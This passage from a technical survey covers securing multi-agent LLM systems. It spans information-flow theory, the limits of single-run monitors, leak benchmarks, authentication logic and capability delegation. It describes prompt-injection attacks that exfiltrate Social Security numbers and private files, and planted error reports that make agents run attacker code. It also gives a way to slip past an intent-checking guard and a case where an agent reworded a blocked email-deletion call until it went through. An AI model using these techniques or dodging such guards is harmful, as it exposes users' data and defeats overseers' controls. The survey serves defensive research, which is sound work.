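McCullough's remedy, restrictiveness, constrains a component at every moment of a run. It groups the component's states so that an outside observer cannot tell the states in one group apart. A confidential input must leave the component in the same group. The same public input, received in any two states of a group, must lead to states that also share a group. If the component can go on to produce a public output from one state in a group, it must be able to do so from every other state in that group. The ledger agent fails because, once it has tossed its coin, one more confidential message changes the only report it can publish. It would pass if it could always send another filler message before publishing its report. McCullough proved that connecting restrictive components produces a restrictive system.

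A language model can't meet this requirement in any useful way, because a confidential message in its context may affect every later token. Restrictiveness also covers only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are, and a model that samples can produce almost any text whatever the secret is. The software around the model has a better chance of meeting the requirement if it keeps the message in a variable that the model never reads, because the message then doesn't change the model's state.

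In the 1990s John McLean studied security properties that require certain runs to exist if others do. For example, if a system can produce two runs, it must also be able to produce a run that combines the confidential inputs of the first with the public events of the second. McLean found that such properties generally survive when components are connected in one direction, but not when they are connected with feedback. In the earlier example, suppose the payments agent sent its filler to a third party instead of to the ledger agent. Its coin toss would then affect only its own report, and comparing the two reports would reveal nothing.

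This may be the most useful classical result for agents, because a company controls the connections even when it cannot analyse the models. But one-way connections are rare in practice, since even a reply of "payment sent" creates feedback. McLean also found that refinement, in which a developer settles a choice that the specification left open, can make a secure system insecure. For example, setting a model's sampling temperature to zero removes any protection the randomness gave.

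Riccardo Focardi and Roberto Gorrieri, also in the 1990s, asked whether any confidential partner could change what an outsider sees. For a component E, they required that

(E | Π) \ H ≈ E \ H for every confidential partner Π.

Here E | Π means E and Π running side by side, \ H closes off all other confidential communication, and ≈ means that an observer could match the public steps of the two systems one by one throughout. The ledger agent fails this test because every report is even when its partner answers each filler message with one of its own, but not when its partner only listens. A stricter version of the property, which applies to every state the component can reach, still holds when components are connected. Checking it requires a complete description of the component's states and steps, which developers can write for the code that passes messages between agents but not for a language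 model.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is less demanding. Each component guarantees something about its output as long as its neighbours meet stated assumptions, and a system is sound if every assumption follows from some component's guarantee. If an attacker writes the reader model's output, the model can't guarantee anything about it, but a parser that accepts only a number can still guarantee that its own output is a number. Stating the assumptions would also have exposed the problem with the activity reports. The ledger agent's report is safe assuming that no other agent publishes anything that depends on its filler messages, but the payments agent does.

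### What a monitor of a single run can enforce

A company that can't prove its agents secure may rely on a monitor instead. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches one run and can only stop it. Whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone. Any violation must also occur at a definite point in the run, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

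The rule "Never pay an account outside the supplier file" meets both conditions. "Every supplier eventually gets a reply" does not, because a reply could always still come later. Noninterference also fails to meet them because it is a hyperproperty, so label checks enforce a stricter rule instead.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to the guards that approve an agent's tool calls one by one. In its example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share the user's free and busy times. The assistant's proposal must not depend on why the user is busy. But the assistant offers slot 10 when a certain busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same slot is a confidential interview. The free slots are the same in both cases, so the choice reveals the interview to anyone who knows how the assistant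 chooses slots.

The purpose condition compares all pairs of runs t and t′ that the assistant can produce:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Low stands for the task and other unprotected inputs, and hi for the calendar's contents. D reduces the calendar to what the purpose allows the assistant to use, which is whether each time is free or busy. Obs is what the assistant sends, and α keeps only the parts that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered. The condition has the same form as the earlier rule for releasing one chosen fact about the ceiling.

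A violation requires two runs with the same free slots but different offers. Any single run therefore complies, because there is no second offer to compare with its own. This implies the main theorem, that a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag any run, and so detects none of these violations. The theorem holds however sophisticated the monitor is, and it also applies to a person who approves proposals one at a time.

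This result depends largely on the definition of a false alarm, which includes any alarm on a run that complies when considered alone, even if the assistant really is leaking. A further theorem partly answers this objection. A harmless assistant that always offers slot 11 and a leaking one that offers it only to work around interviews can produce exactly the same run, so any decision about whether to raise an alarm on that run will be wrong for one of them.

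The result also requires the assistant to have some choice left after D is fixed. If the policy said "offer the earliest free slot", ordinary code could check each proposal against the calendar. Removing the choice is therefore the easiest solution where users can accept it.

### Nine judges and six guardrails

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the assistant's actions one step at a time. They used ten versions of the calendar scenario and ran each three times. Eight models never blocked anything in the leaking pair. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action there in three of its 30 trials, but it also blocked a harmless control once. In every trial, all nine models blocked an obvious attack, an injected instruction to forward data outside.

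When the same models saw both runs together, eight of them caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17. The models were bound to fail on single runs because they lacked the information they needed. The paired result is more informative, since it shows that most current models can recognise the problem when given both runs.

The researchers also compared six guardrails against eight kinds of violation, such as leaving the user's task or exceeding the user's consent. Approval of each tool call covers none of the eight. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one. RTBAS, which tracks where data came from, covers three, and CaMeL covers five. FIDES and SAFEFLOW each cover seven, one of the seven only with some false alarms. None of the six covers the purpose violation. The researchers rated the published designs without running the software,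 and they were deliberately generous. For example, they rated SAFEFLOW level with FIDES even though a language model decides when SAFEFLOW's labels may change.

A separate experiment tested whether an agent would gradually exceed a user's consent. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent based on Qwen3-30B shared calendar details in steps that were each acceptable but together exceeded the total the user had allowed. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made little difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit. This kind of violation can be detected within one run, so the guard needed only a record of what the agent had already shared.

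### Ways around the limit

A company can accept false alarms. Under the strict labeling rule, an assistant that has read why slots are busy can no longer write to colleagues, which prevents the leak but also blocks nearly every legitimate proposal.

It can also change the reasons in a test calendar between runs and check whether the offers change. This at least doubles the number of runs, and someone has to define D and α. If the agent samples its output, the test also gives only statistical assurance. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, they found no leak in 80 episodes, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 episodes without a leak, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even then, the bound would apply only to the situations tested.

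Whether the audit finds a leak also depends on α. An early analysis reported a leak that persisted across repetitions, but the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and only phrased one word differently. The researchers dismissed the result because their α ignores phrasing. If the phrasing did vary with the hidden reason, though, an observer could learn something about that reason from it, just as the supplier could learn from "thanks" and "thank you".

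Secure multi-execution, which Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed in 2010, prevents the leak instead of detecting it. The system runs one copy of the program for each security level. For the calendar, a public copy receives only the free slots and writes to colleagues, while a private copy receives everything and sends its output only to the user. The public copy's proposal cannot depend on the interview because that copy never had the information. The method doesn't need a well-behaved model or any statistics, but the system must also keep the private copy from affecting the timing of the public copy's messages.

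The computation required grows with the number of labels. Running two copies may be practical, but the 21 labels in Sandhu's military example could require 21 copies. Copies of a language model may also disagree, so the private copy might tell the user about slot 10 while the public copy offers colleagues slot 11. Showing the private copy what the public copy has sent avoids this, and the labels allow it. The public copy also cannot use private information for legitimate purposes, such as recognising that the interview could not move but the other meeting could. In the purchase example, a coordinator that negotiates without seeing the ceiling is already a public copy.

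### What agents tell each other

Tests that check only the final output of a group of agents can miss most of the data that moves between them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this in 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task requires three. Two domain experts chose the permitted fields. Half of the scenarios include an attack. The study covers 4,979 runs with five models of the GPT-4o generation.

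| Where an unnecessary private field appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Groups of agents therefore leaked less private data in their final outputs than single agents did, but spread more of it internally. The single agents worked on 400 scenarios and the groups on a different 600, so the tasks may explain part of the difference in final outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that an audit of final outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is 68.9% minus 27.2%, so it is a share of all runs. Such an audit misses about 60% of the runs with a leak.

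This benchmark uses a strict definition of "leak". A scheduling agent that passes a diagnosis to a billing agent counts as leaking even if no outsider sees it. This standard is reasonable for privacy law, which limits unnecessary sharing within an organisation, but the 68.8% does not measure how often outsiders obtained data. A language model judge made most of the detections, and an expert who checked 100 of them agreed with 94.

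*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could obtain private data from a system of agents. In the system, an orchestrator passes questions to a database agent and can have a notification agent send emails. The database agent can read a private table of Social Security numbers only when the current user has permission. The attacker has no such permission but can place text in a public table, such as through a complaint form. When an authorised employee later asks a harmless question, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches the numbers. It then gets the orchestrator to have the notification agent email them to the attacker. The access control works as designed, because the employee is allowed to see the numbers.

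Each of five models completed 3,000 runs, covering ten attacks in two versions, five questions and three database sizes, with each combination repeated ten times. The table shows the number of questions per successful theft, averaged across the database sizes.

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
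| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

At a company where 100 people each ask one question a day, even one theft in 500 questions would expose the data within about five days. All five models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

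The results for mixed systems are more relevant to composition. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, an attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4 had no failures in the main test, but it failed occasionally when Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and had the attack copy the numbers into the public table instead.

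Answers that are each permissible can also reveal a secret when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and tests it by splitting information between agents. For example, one agent may hold a table that links customer numbers to names, and another may hold a table that links customer numbers to products. Neither table is sensitive by itself, but someone who queries both agents can learn that a named person bought a glucose meter, which suggests diabetes.

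The label lattice can't express this restriction directly. Under Denning's rules, if two items may each flow to a person, anything computed from both may too. A company that wants to protect the combination has to restrict at least one of the tables, or make access depend on what the person has already received. Tracking what each person has received requires a record shared by all the agents, since an agent that knows only its own answers can't tell when its next answer will complete the combination. Even a shared record fails if two people each ask one question and then share the answers.

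### Keeping security facts intact between controls

Companies usually combine several controls, such as a label tracker, a policy check and a payment gateway, often from different suppliers. *SoK* describes how a series of valid exchanges can become unsafe when a translation or summary drops the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision depends on. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to this problem.

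Suppose the finance department approves a payment to "the supplier's account on file", and software called an adapter replaces that phrase with an account number. An attacker who has taken over the adapter can make it insert a thief's number and sign the result. The signature proves who produced the number, but not that the number matches what finance approved. A payment permit issued afterwards would protect the thief's number from further change.

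Zheng and Yang give each component a contract with four parts:

C = (A, G, P, M).

A is what the component assumes about its input, and G is what it guarantees about its output. P lists the fields it must not change. M lists the changes it may make and how to check each one. The adapter's contract might assume that finance has approved the payment, guarantee a complete account number and preserve the amount. The adapter could change the destination only if a trusted directory had signed a statement linking "the supplier's account on file" to that exact number. The adapter cannot forge this statement. The gateway checks the whole chain before it pays, and each permit works only once.

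If the chain starts with a genuine grant, every contract holds, and no payment can bypass the final check, then every payment provably traces back to that grant, even if an attacker controls the model that plans the work. The trusted computing base includes the directory, the parties that approve outside data, and the final gateway. If the directory lists the wrong account, the system will pay that account.

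The tests covered 32 types of fault in four kinds of work, with 20 variations of each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful action. The system allowed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred 200 unclear tasks to a person. Another system, which checked the policy first and then locked the final action against changes, failed in 65.6% of attacks because neither control covered the step in between. Checking and completing an action took about 7 milliseconds.

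These figures show that the software implements its own rules. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, designed both the faults and the checks, and they ran no language models. The 65.6% figure depends on which faults they chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail. Using the design would require every supplier in the chain to produce the signed records.

*AGATE* requires less of the other components. It fingerprints the text an agent reads in 12-character stretches and looks for matches in what the agent later sends. In one of its scenarios, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check", which is really a password, from a file into an internet address record that outsiders can read. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine actions, but *AGATE* can link them because the same text appears in both.

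The tool call that the attacker wanted appeared in all 12 business scenarios tested on a platform where *AGATE* could only record events, and in two of the 12 on a platform where it could block them. The platforms differed in other ways, so blocking may not explain the whole difference. One of the two calls was a legitimate message to the right person. In the other case, *AGATE* refused a call to a simulated tool for permanently deleting emails, but the agent reworded the request and got it through.

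Text matching also interferes with ordinary work, since much office work consists of copying text. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, *AGATE* refused at least one step. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of a file's contents. A label attached to the data would have survived the rewording, but *AGATE* works with existing agent platforms without changing their code, and those platforms do not carry labels.

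## Establishing who sent a request and for whom

Labels, approvals and contracts between components all name principals, so they protect the company only if its software can tell which principal sent a message. Suppose the payments agent receives the request "Coordinator, for the buyer: pay $58,400 to account 7714". Ordinary code has to establish which cryptographic key signed the request, which principal that key represents, and on whose behalf that principal is acting. Each question needs its own check, because a thief can make valid signatures with a stolen key, and the real coordinator may pass on a request that the buyer never made.

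### An attacker who controls the network

An agent signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A signature alone does not make an exchange secure, because an attacker can copy a signed payment request and send it again the next day, and the signature will still be valid.

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the attacker that most later analyses assume. It can read, block, alter and replay every message on the network, and start conversations of its own. It cannot break the cryptography, so it can decrypt or sign only with keys it has obtained. The model treats messages as symbols that the attacker combines and takes apart by fixed rules, so software can search for attacks. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that such an attacker could impersonate an honest party in a well-known protocol from 1978, and that adding a name to one message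 fixed the flaw.

Tamarin and ProVerif are among the most widely used tools for this search. As *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) explains, Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that rewrite a collection of facts, and lets the user guide a proof by hand. ProVerif uses a notation for communicating processes and relies mainly on automation. The user states a property, and the tool may prove it for any number of simultaneous sessions, produce an attack, or fail to reach an answer. For the laptops, one property might be

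Paid(r, a, n) at time i ⟹ Authorised(r, a, n) at some time j < i,

where r is the order, a the account and n the amount. This rules out a payment that the buyer never authorised, but it permits the replay, because the second payment also has an earlier authorisation. The company needs a stronger property, under which each authorisation accounts for at most one payment.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin to analyze four protocols: x402, MPP, ACP and AP2. They assumed that an attacker controls the network and that the agent might alter or repeat requests. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new inconsistencies. In one, the x402 rules for the Cardano blockchain let a seller deliver while payment is pending, so the seller goes unpaid if the blockchain then drops the payment. Requiring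 confirmation before delivery removed the flaw from the model and still allowed normal sales. Jiang and colleagues confirmed ten representative findings outside the models, some only by checking software interfaces or data formats, so the other findings are weaker evidence about running systems.

*The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) points out that Tamarin's attacker cannot exploit timing or weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms. The analysis also treats a message's text as a symbol. It can show that the coordinator signed a sentence, but it cannot represent a sentence that persuades the coordinator to sign something else.

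### Flaws in Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol

A participant can also do harm while following a protocol's rules. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.0.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol, assuming that every party obeys every requirement and turns on every optional safeguard. With the help of language models, they converted the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then looked for attacks that the rules allow and confirmed 11 flaws.

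One weakness is that agents can keep a conversation's history under an identifier, but the protocol does not record who owns the conversation. A rival buyer who learned the identifier of the company's negotiation could open a new task in that conversation. The supplier's sales agent would then have access to the company's messages when answering the rival, and the rival's messages would influence what the agent told the company next.

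Another flaw is that each agent authenticates only its immediate caller. Suppose the coordinator delegates delivery to a logistics agent, which delegates it to a courier's agent, and the courier's agent asks for a password to the building's booking system. The request travels back to the buyer and appears to come from the coordinator. Neither the buyer nor the system that issues the password can tell which agent originally asked for it, and a dishonest logistics agent can keep the password for later use.

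The protocol also lets agents describe their own skills. A signed description proves who published it, but not that the agent can do the work. Other flaws include updates that continue after a client has lost access, unverified notification addresses, and circular delegations in which every agent waits for another.

Lotfi and colleagues checked the three flaws described above with Alloy and TLA+, tools that search models of a system for violations. In each case the existing rules allowed an attack, and adding the missing mechanism removed it. They did not use ProVerif because it assumes an attacker who controls the network, while theirs follows the rules. Their list of flaws may be incomplete. Their F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision (11 out of 15) with the share of real flaws found, is correct only if the search missed nothing, and they had no independent list of flaws to test that.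 An implementation can also add protections that the specification omits.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used TLA+ to analyse five protocols, including Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. They report 35 findings about the specifications, supported by 80 tests of real software. They also report 30 other failures that appear only when protocols or servers work together. MCP requires servers to reject unauthorised requests, but it only recommends asking for a user's consent and logging security events. It specifies no way to verify a server's claims about its capabilities.

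In Zheng and colleagues' main example, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read files. Instructions hidden in a page make the agent read a private file and send it out through the first server. Every message is valid, and neither server is responsible for enforcing the rule that a web page must not authorise reading a file. Zheng and colleagues found no protocol that assigned responsibility for such rules. Their total of 35 includes violations, which they define as failures of mandatory requirements, as well as missing recommendations and protections that they think a protocol should have.

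### The logic of "says" and "speaks for"

After verifying a key, a system must still determine whose authority the message carries. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) gives a logic for doing this. "A says s" means that the system attributes statement s to principal A. Keys count as principals, so a valid signature by key K on s establishes "K says s". The main rules are as follows.

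- **Speaks for.** "A ⇒ B" means that A speaks for B. If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.
- **Handoff.** If A says that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A. Principals may give away their own authority.
- **Quoting.** "(A quoting B) says s" means that A says that B says s. B may never have said it.
- **Joint statements.** "(A ∧ B) says s" means that A says s and B says s.
- **For.** "A for B" is A acting with authority that B has delegated. The rule is (B ∧ (A quoting B)) ⇒ (A for B), so it takes both parties to set up a delegation.

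Let C be the coordinator, B the buyer and K the coordinator's key. The company's directory, which is trusted to state which keys belong to whom, has certified K and the buyer's key. The payments agent can then reason like this.

| Step | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K says (B says pay) | The signature on the request is valid |
| 2 | K ⇒ C | The directory's certificate, by handoff |
| 3 | C says (B says pay) | Steps 1 and 2 |
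| 4 | (C quoting B) says pay | Definition of quoting |
| 5 | B says ((C quoting B) ⇒ (C for B)) | The buyer's signed delegation |
| 6 | (C quoting B) says ((C quoting B) ⇒ (C for B)) | The coordinator's signed acceptance |
| 7 | (C quoting B) ⇒ (C for B) | Steps 5 and 6, by the rule for "for" and then handoff |
| 8 | (C for B) says pay | Steps 4 and 7 |

If the company's access list allows "coordinator for buyer" to order payments, the payments agent should accept the request. Step 2 works only because the directory speaks for the coordinator. The directory could therefore issue any statement in the coordinator's name, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. Step 5 is just as important because any agent can sign a message that quotes the buyer, and such a message has no authority without the delegation.

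Now suppose an email asks for payment to account 9902, and the reader agent passes this on. If the coordinator reports the source accurately, the payments agent can derive only

(C quoting reader quoting email) says pay 9902.

The buyer's delegation covers the coordinator when it quotes the buyer. To continue the derivation, the payments agent would need a statement from the buyer that the email's author may speak for the buyer. No such statement exists, so the agent cannot complete the derivation.

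In the original fraud, however, the coordinator did not report the source. It took the number from the reader's summary and requested the payment in the buyer's name. All eight steps then succeed with account 9902, even though the buyer never mentioned that account. The delegation in step 5 lets the coordinator put words in the buyer's mouth. The remedy is the earlier check against the supplier file, written here as an access rule:

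pay n to a if (C for B) says pay(n, a) and the supplier file says account(supplier) = a.

The premise "the supplier file says account(supplier) = 9902" is missing because the file lists account 7714. Labels could also help if ordinary code held the signing key and quoted the buyer only for values with a trusted label.

In this logic, the identity flaw in the Agent2Agent protocol is that a receiving agent can reach step 3 for its immediate caller but has no standard way to obtain the delegation in step 5. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original principal and every agent in between, together with credentials that only the intended agent can use.

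### Principals with no common administrator

The company's directory can't certify the supplier's sales agent, because the supplier decides which agents work for it. Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy addressed this kind of problem in 1996 with PolicyMaker, and called the approach trust management. PolicyMaker checks directly whether a set of signed credentials proves that a request complies with the local policy, instead of first identifying the sender and then looking up its permissions. Policies and credentials are small programs, which makes them very flexible, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether they prove compliance.

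SPKI/SDSI, from the late 1990s, has no global directory of names. Each principal defines names under its own key, and other principals can link to them. The company can refer to "my supplier's sales agent", where the company defines "my supplier" and the supplier defines "sales agent".

The RT languages, which Ninghui Li, John Mitchell and William Winsborough introduced in 2002, combine such names with roles. A rule can name a member of a role, include everyone in another role, follow a link from one party's role to another's, or require membership of two roles at once. For the purchase, three rules are enough:

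1. Company.supplier ← Supplier
2. Supplier.agent ← SalesAgent
3. Company.seller ← Company.supplier.agent

Under the last rule, anyone that one of the company's suppliers names as its agent is a seller, so SalesAgent is a seller. If the supplier adds another agent during the negotiation, it signs one more credential, and the company doesn't have to change anything. The supplier can name a hundred agents this way, so any limit on answers about the ceiling has to apply to all of them combined.

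In the basic RT language, more credentials can only add permissions. This is convenient when credentials are scattered across many machines, because a missing one can cause a wrongful refusal but never a wrongful approval. But nobody can withdraw a permission by issuing another credential, so a company that needs to withdraw permissions has to give credentials short lifetimes or ask the issuer whether each one is still valid.

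### Delegations need labels too

A list of who may act for whom can itself reveal secrets, and an attacker may try to add to it. In *Flow-Limited Authorization* (2015), Owen Arden, Jed Liu and Andrew Myers argued that authorization and information-flow control therefore can't be designed separately. Their model, FLAM, gives every delegation a label and applies information-flow rules to the search for a proof that one party may act for another.

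Suppose the company has secretly hired a broker to approach the supplier as if it were an independent customer. It stores three delegations.

| Delegation | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Finance may act for the buyer | Company and supplier | Trusted |
| The broker may act for the buyer | Company | Trusted |
| Northside Accounts may act for the supplier (from an email) | Company and supplier | Untrusted |

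The sales agent asks the coordinator to confirm that the broker acts for the buyer. An ordinary checker would search all three entries and answer yes, which would reveal the secret. In FLAM, the query has a label too. The supplier will see the answer, so the search may use only delegations that the supplier may read. The supplier may not read the broker's entry, so the result is "not proved". The supplier would get the same result if there were no broker, so the answer satisfies noninterference.

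When the payments agent asks the same question, the answer stays inside the company, so the search can use the broker's entry and finds a proof. If the payments agent asks whether Northside Accounts may receive the supplier's money, it needs a trusted answer. The only supporting entry came from an email, so the result is again "not proved".

The search can also leak information. To find a credential, the company may have to query the supplier's server, and the query reveals what the company is considering. FLAM therefore labels queries and sends them only to machines permitted to receive them. As a result, a legitimate request can fail even when a proof exists, because the search isn't allowed to use it.

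A false delegation can do more harm than a false payment request. Under Myers and Liskov's labels, anyone who may act for the buyer may also read any data the buyer may read. If an attacker can get the system to accept the entry "the supplier may act for the buyer", the supplier may read the ceiling, even though no code has declassified it. FLAM's main guarantee, robust authorization, is that attackers can't influence authorization decisions or learn confidential trust relations.

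### Valid signatures from misled agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested signed messages in a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. Each message carried a signature and a record of the agent it came from, the task, and the earlier contributors (its provenance). Agents set aside unsigned messages. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each. The table shows how often an agent acted outside its permitted scope, by the attack's entry point.

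| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Coordination by the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| The same, with signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| All four defences tested | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing made no difference to attacks through tool outputs, the most successful kind. This is expected, because a hostile web page influences the agent before the agent signs anything.

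The fall from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy write that injected instructions can't forge a signature. But in the most successful attack on messages, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, and that agent has a valid key. The provenance record would help if receivers rejected messages with an outside source in their history, but the paper describes no such rule. They credit signing with stopping three of the four attacks in this category. The fourth succeeded 28% of the time without signing, so if signing didn't affect it, the average across all four would still be at least 7%.

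The overall figure has a similar problem. The paper gives an attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but its results by category average about 3.2%. The models date from 2024, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences. The result for tool outputs is more credible because it follows from where the signature is applied.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested an attack that changes a user's requirements before they are signed. An orchestrator extracted the requirements from the user's request and signed them for the agents that followed. The researchers added one line to the request that told the orchestrator to withdraw, rewrite or omit a requirement. The share of tasks that ended in an unsafe action rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with signing, and from 14.6% to 41.7% in the matching condition without it. Each condition had 48 tasks, so the two results under attack differ by only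 two tasks. The researchers had predicted that signing would not help. They report these figures for one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the rates may not carry over to larger ones, but the mechanism, in which the signature protects requirements the attacker has already changed, doesn't depend on the model.

An agent that signs its own results can also attach any claim to them, such as "approved by finance". In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages that carry evidence, software separate from the agent signs each message. A claim of approval counts as proven only if the named person approved a request that this software created for that exact tool call, so the coordinator could not invent an approval.

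Signing keys can leak as well. In a test by Safin and colleagues, the attacker held the secret that signs the agents' tokens. A policy check, which independently determined what the task allowed, contained the attack, while the signed token alone did not.

### Tying a request to what the user meant

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a credential that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The credential identifies the agent and the user, lists the agent's permissions and limitations, and carries the user's signature. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons, so services could adopt it without replacing their login systems.

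Listing an agent's limitations in its credential can prevent mistakes that don't involve an attacker. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal but can't process video. The portal assumes the agent can see everything a doctor can, and the agent makes a recommendation without a specialist's video assessment. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

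Payment protocols bind the user to more specific terms. In AP2, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If the buyer signs "40 laptops, at most $60,000, to the account on file", code can compare each field with the payment, but such a mandate can't cover a condition that has no field. The supplier must not see the mandate, because it would contain the buyer's price ceiling.

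*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) also tries to check the meaning of the request. A central service, which is not a language model, issues a signed token for every delegation. Each token contains the permitted actions, a description of the subtask, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the previous token, so an auditor can trace any action back to the user. The service enforces seven properties, six of which are exact, such as the rule that no agent passes on more authority than it received. A model checker found no violation of these six in about 2.7 million states of the design.

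The seventh property is that each subtask preserves the user's intent. The service first looks for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. The service overrides the model's finding of a contradiction if the subtask's description contains a harmless-looking word, such as "verify", and no suspicious ones. An attacker who knows this can bypass the model's check by including "verify" and avoiding suspicious words.

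Patil tested the design on 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks. With an off-the-shelf model, the intent check caught 13.3% of the attacks. After training on 190 examples of government delegations, its detection rate rose to 88.3%. But when Patil reworded attacks to sound innocent, 20 out of 23 got past the intent check. Checks on which operations an agent calls and what type of output it produces caught all 150 attacks without the intent check, and blocked none of the 366 harmless requests. Those results depend on tags that stated the type of each simulated output, such as "demographic profile". A real agent's report would not come with a reliable tag.

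Better training would not solve the whole problem. Patil lists eight descriptions that fit both a legitimate and a harmful task. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers, and checking the wording alone cannot distinguish the two. There are no agreed rules for what a request in English permits, whereas a programming language defines what its programs do.

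The same difficulty affects a policy derived from the user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem how to verify that a policy captures the constraints the user intended. If the buyer signs "get 40 laptops from our usual supplier", the signature proves that the buyer chose those words, but not whether "usual" means the supplier with the most orders or the one the company used last. The company can have code turn the request into a form with named fields for the buyer to sign, but the buyer then has to notice if the form lists the wrong supplier.

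## Passing limited authority down a chain of agents

A signature can prove that the coordinator sent a payment request for the buyer, but the payments agent may have far more power than the request needs. If the agent can pay any account, anyone who misleads it can send money to any account. The company can limit the damage by giving each agent only the authority its task requires, and by letting agents reduce the authority they pass on but never increase it.

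### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

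Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority to serve someone who lacks it. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply, so knowing the file's name would be useless. (Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on this principle.)

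The payments agent is a confused deputy too. The account number came from a stranger's email, while the authority to pay came from the company. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem by the condition

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where R lists who may access what. In its example, an employee who may not see the salary database asks an agent with access to show everyone's pay. The condition also fits Hardy's compiler, but it misses the laptop fraud, because the user who started the purchase is the buyer, who may order payments. The party without the right is the author of the email. To catch the fraud, the condition would have to apply to whoever supplied the account number, which again requires a label on the number.

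### Hijacking the flow of control

In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator decides which agent to call next by reading the other agents' reports, including their error messages. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this by planting false error reports in web pages and files. An agent that read one of these passed the report to the orchestrator, which tried to fix the supposed error by having another agent run the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking and treat it as a case of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

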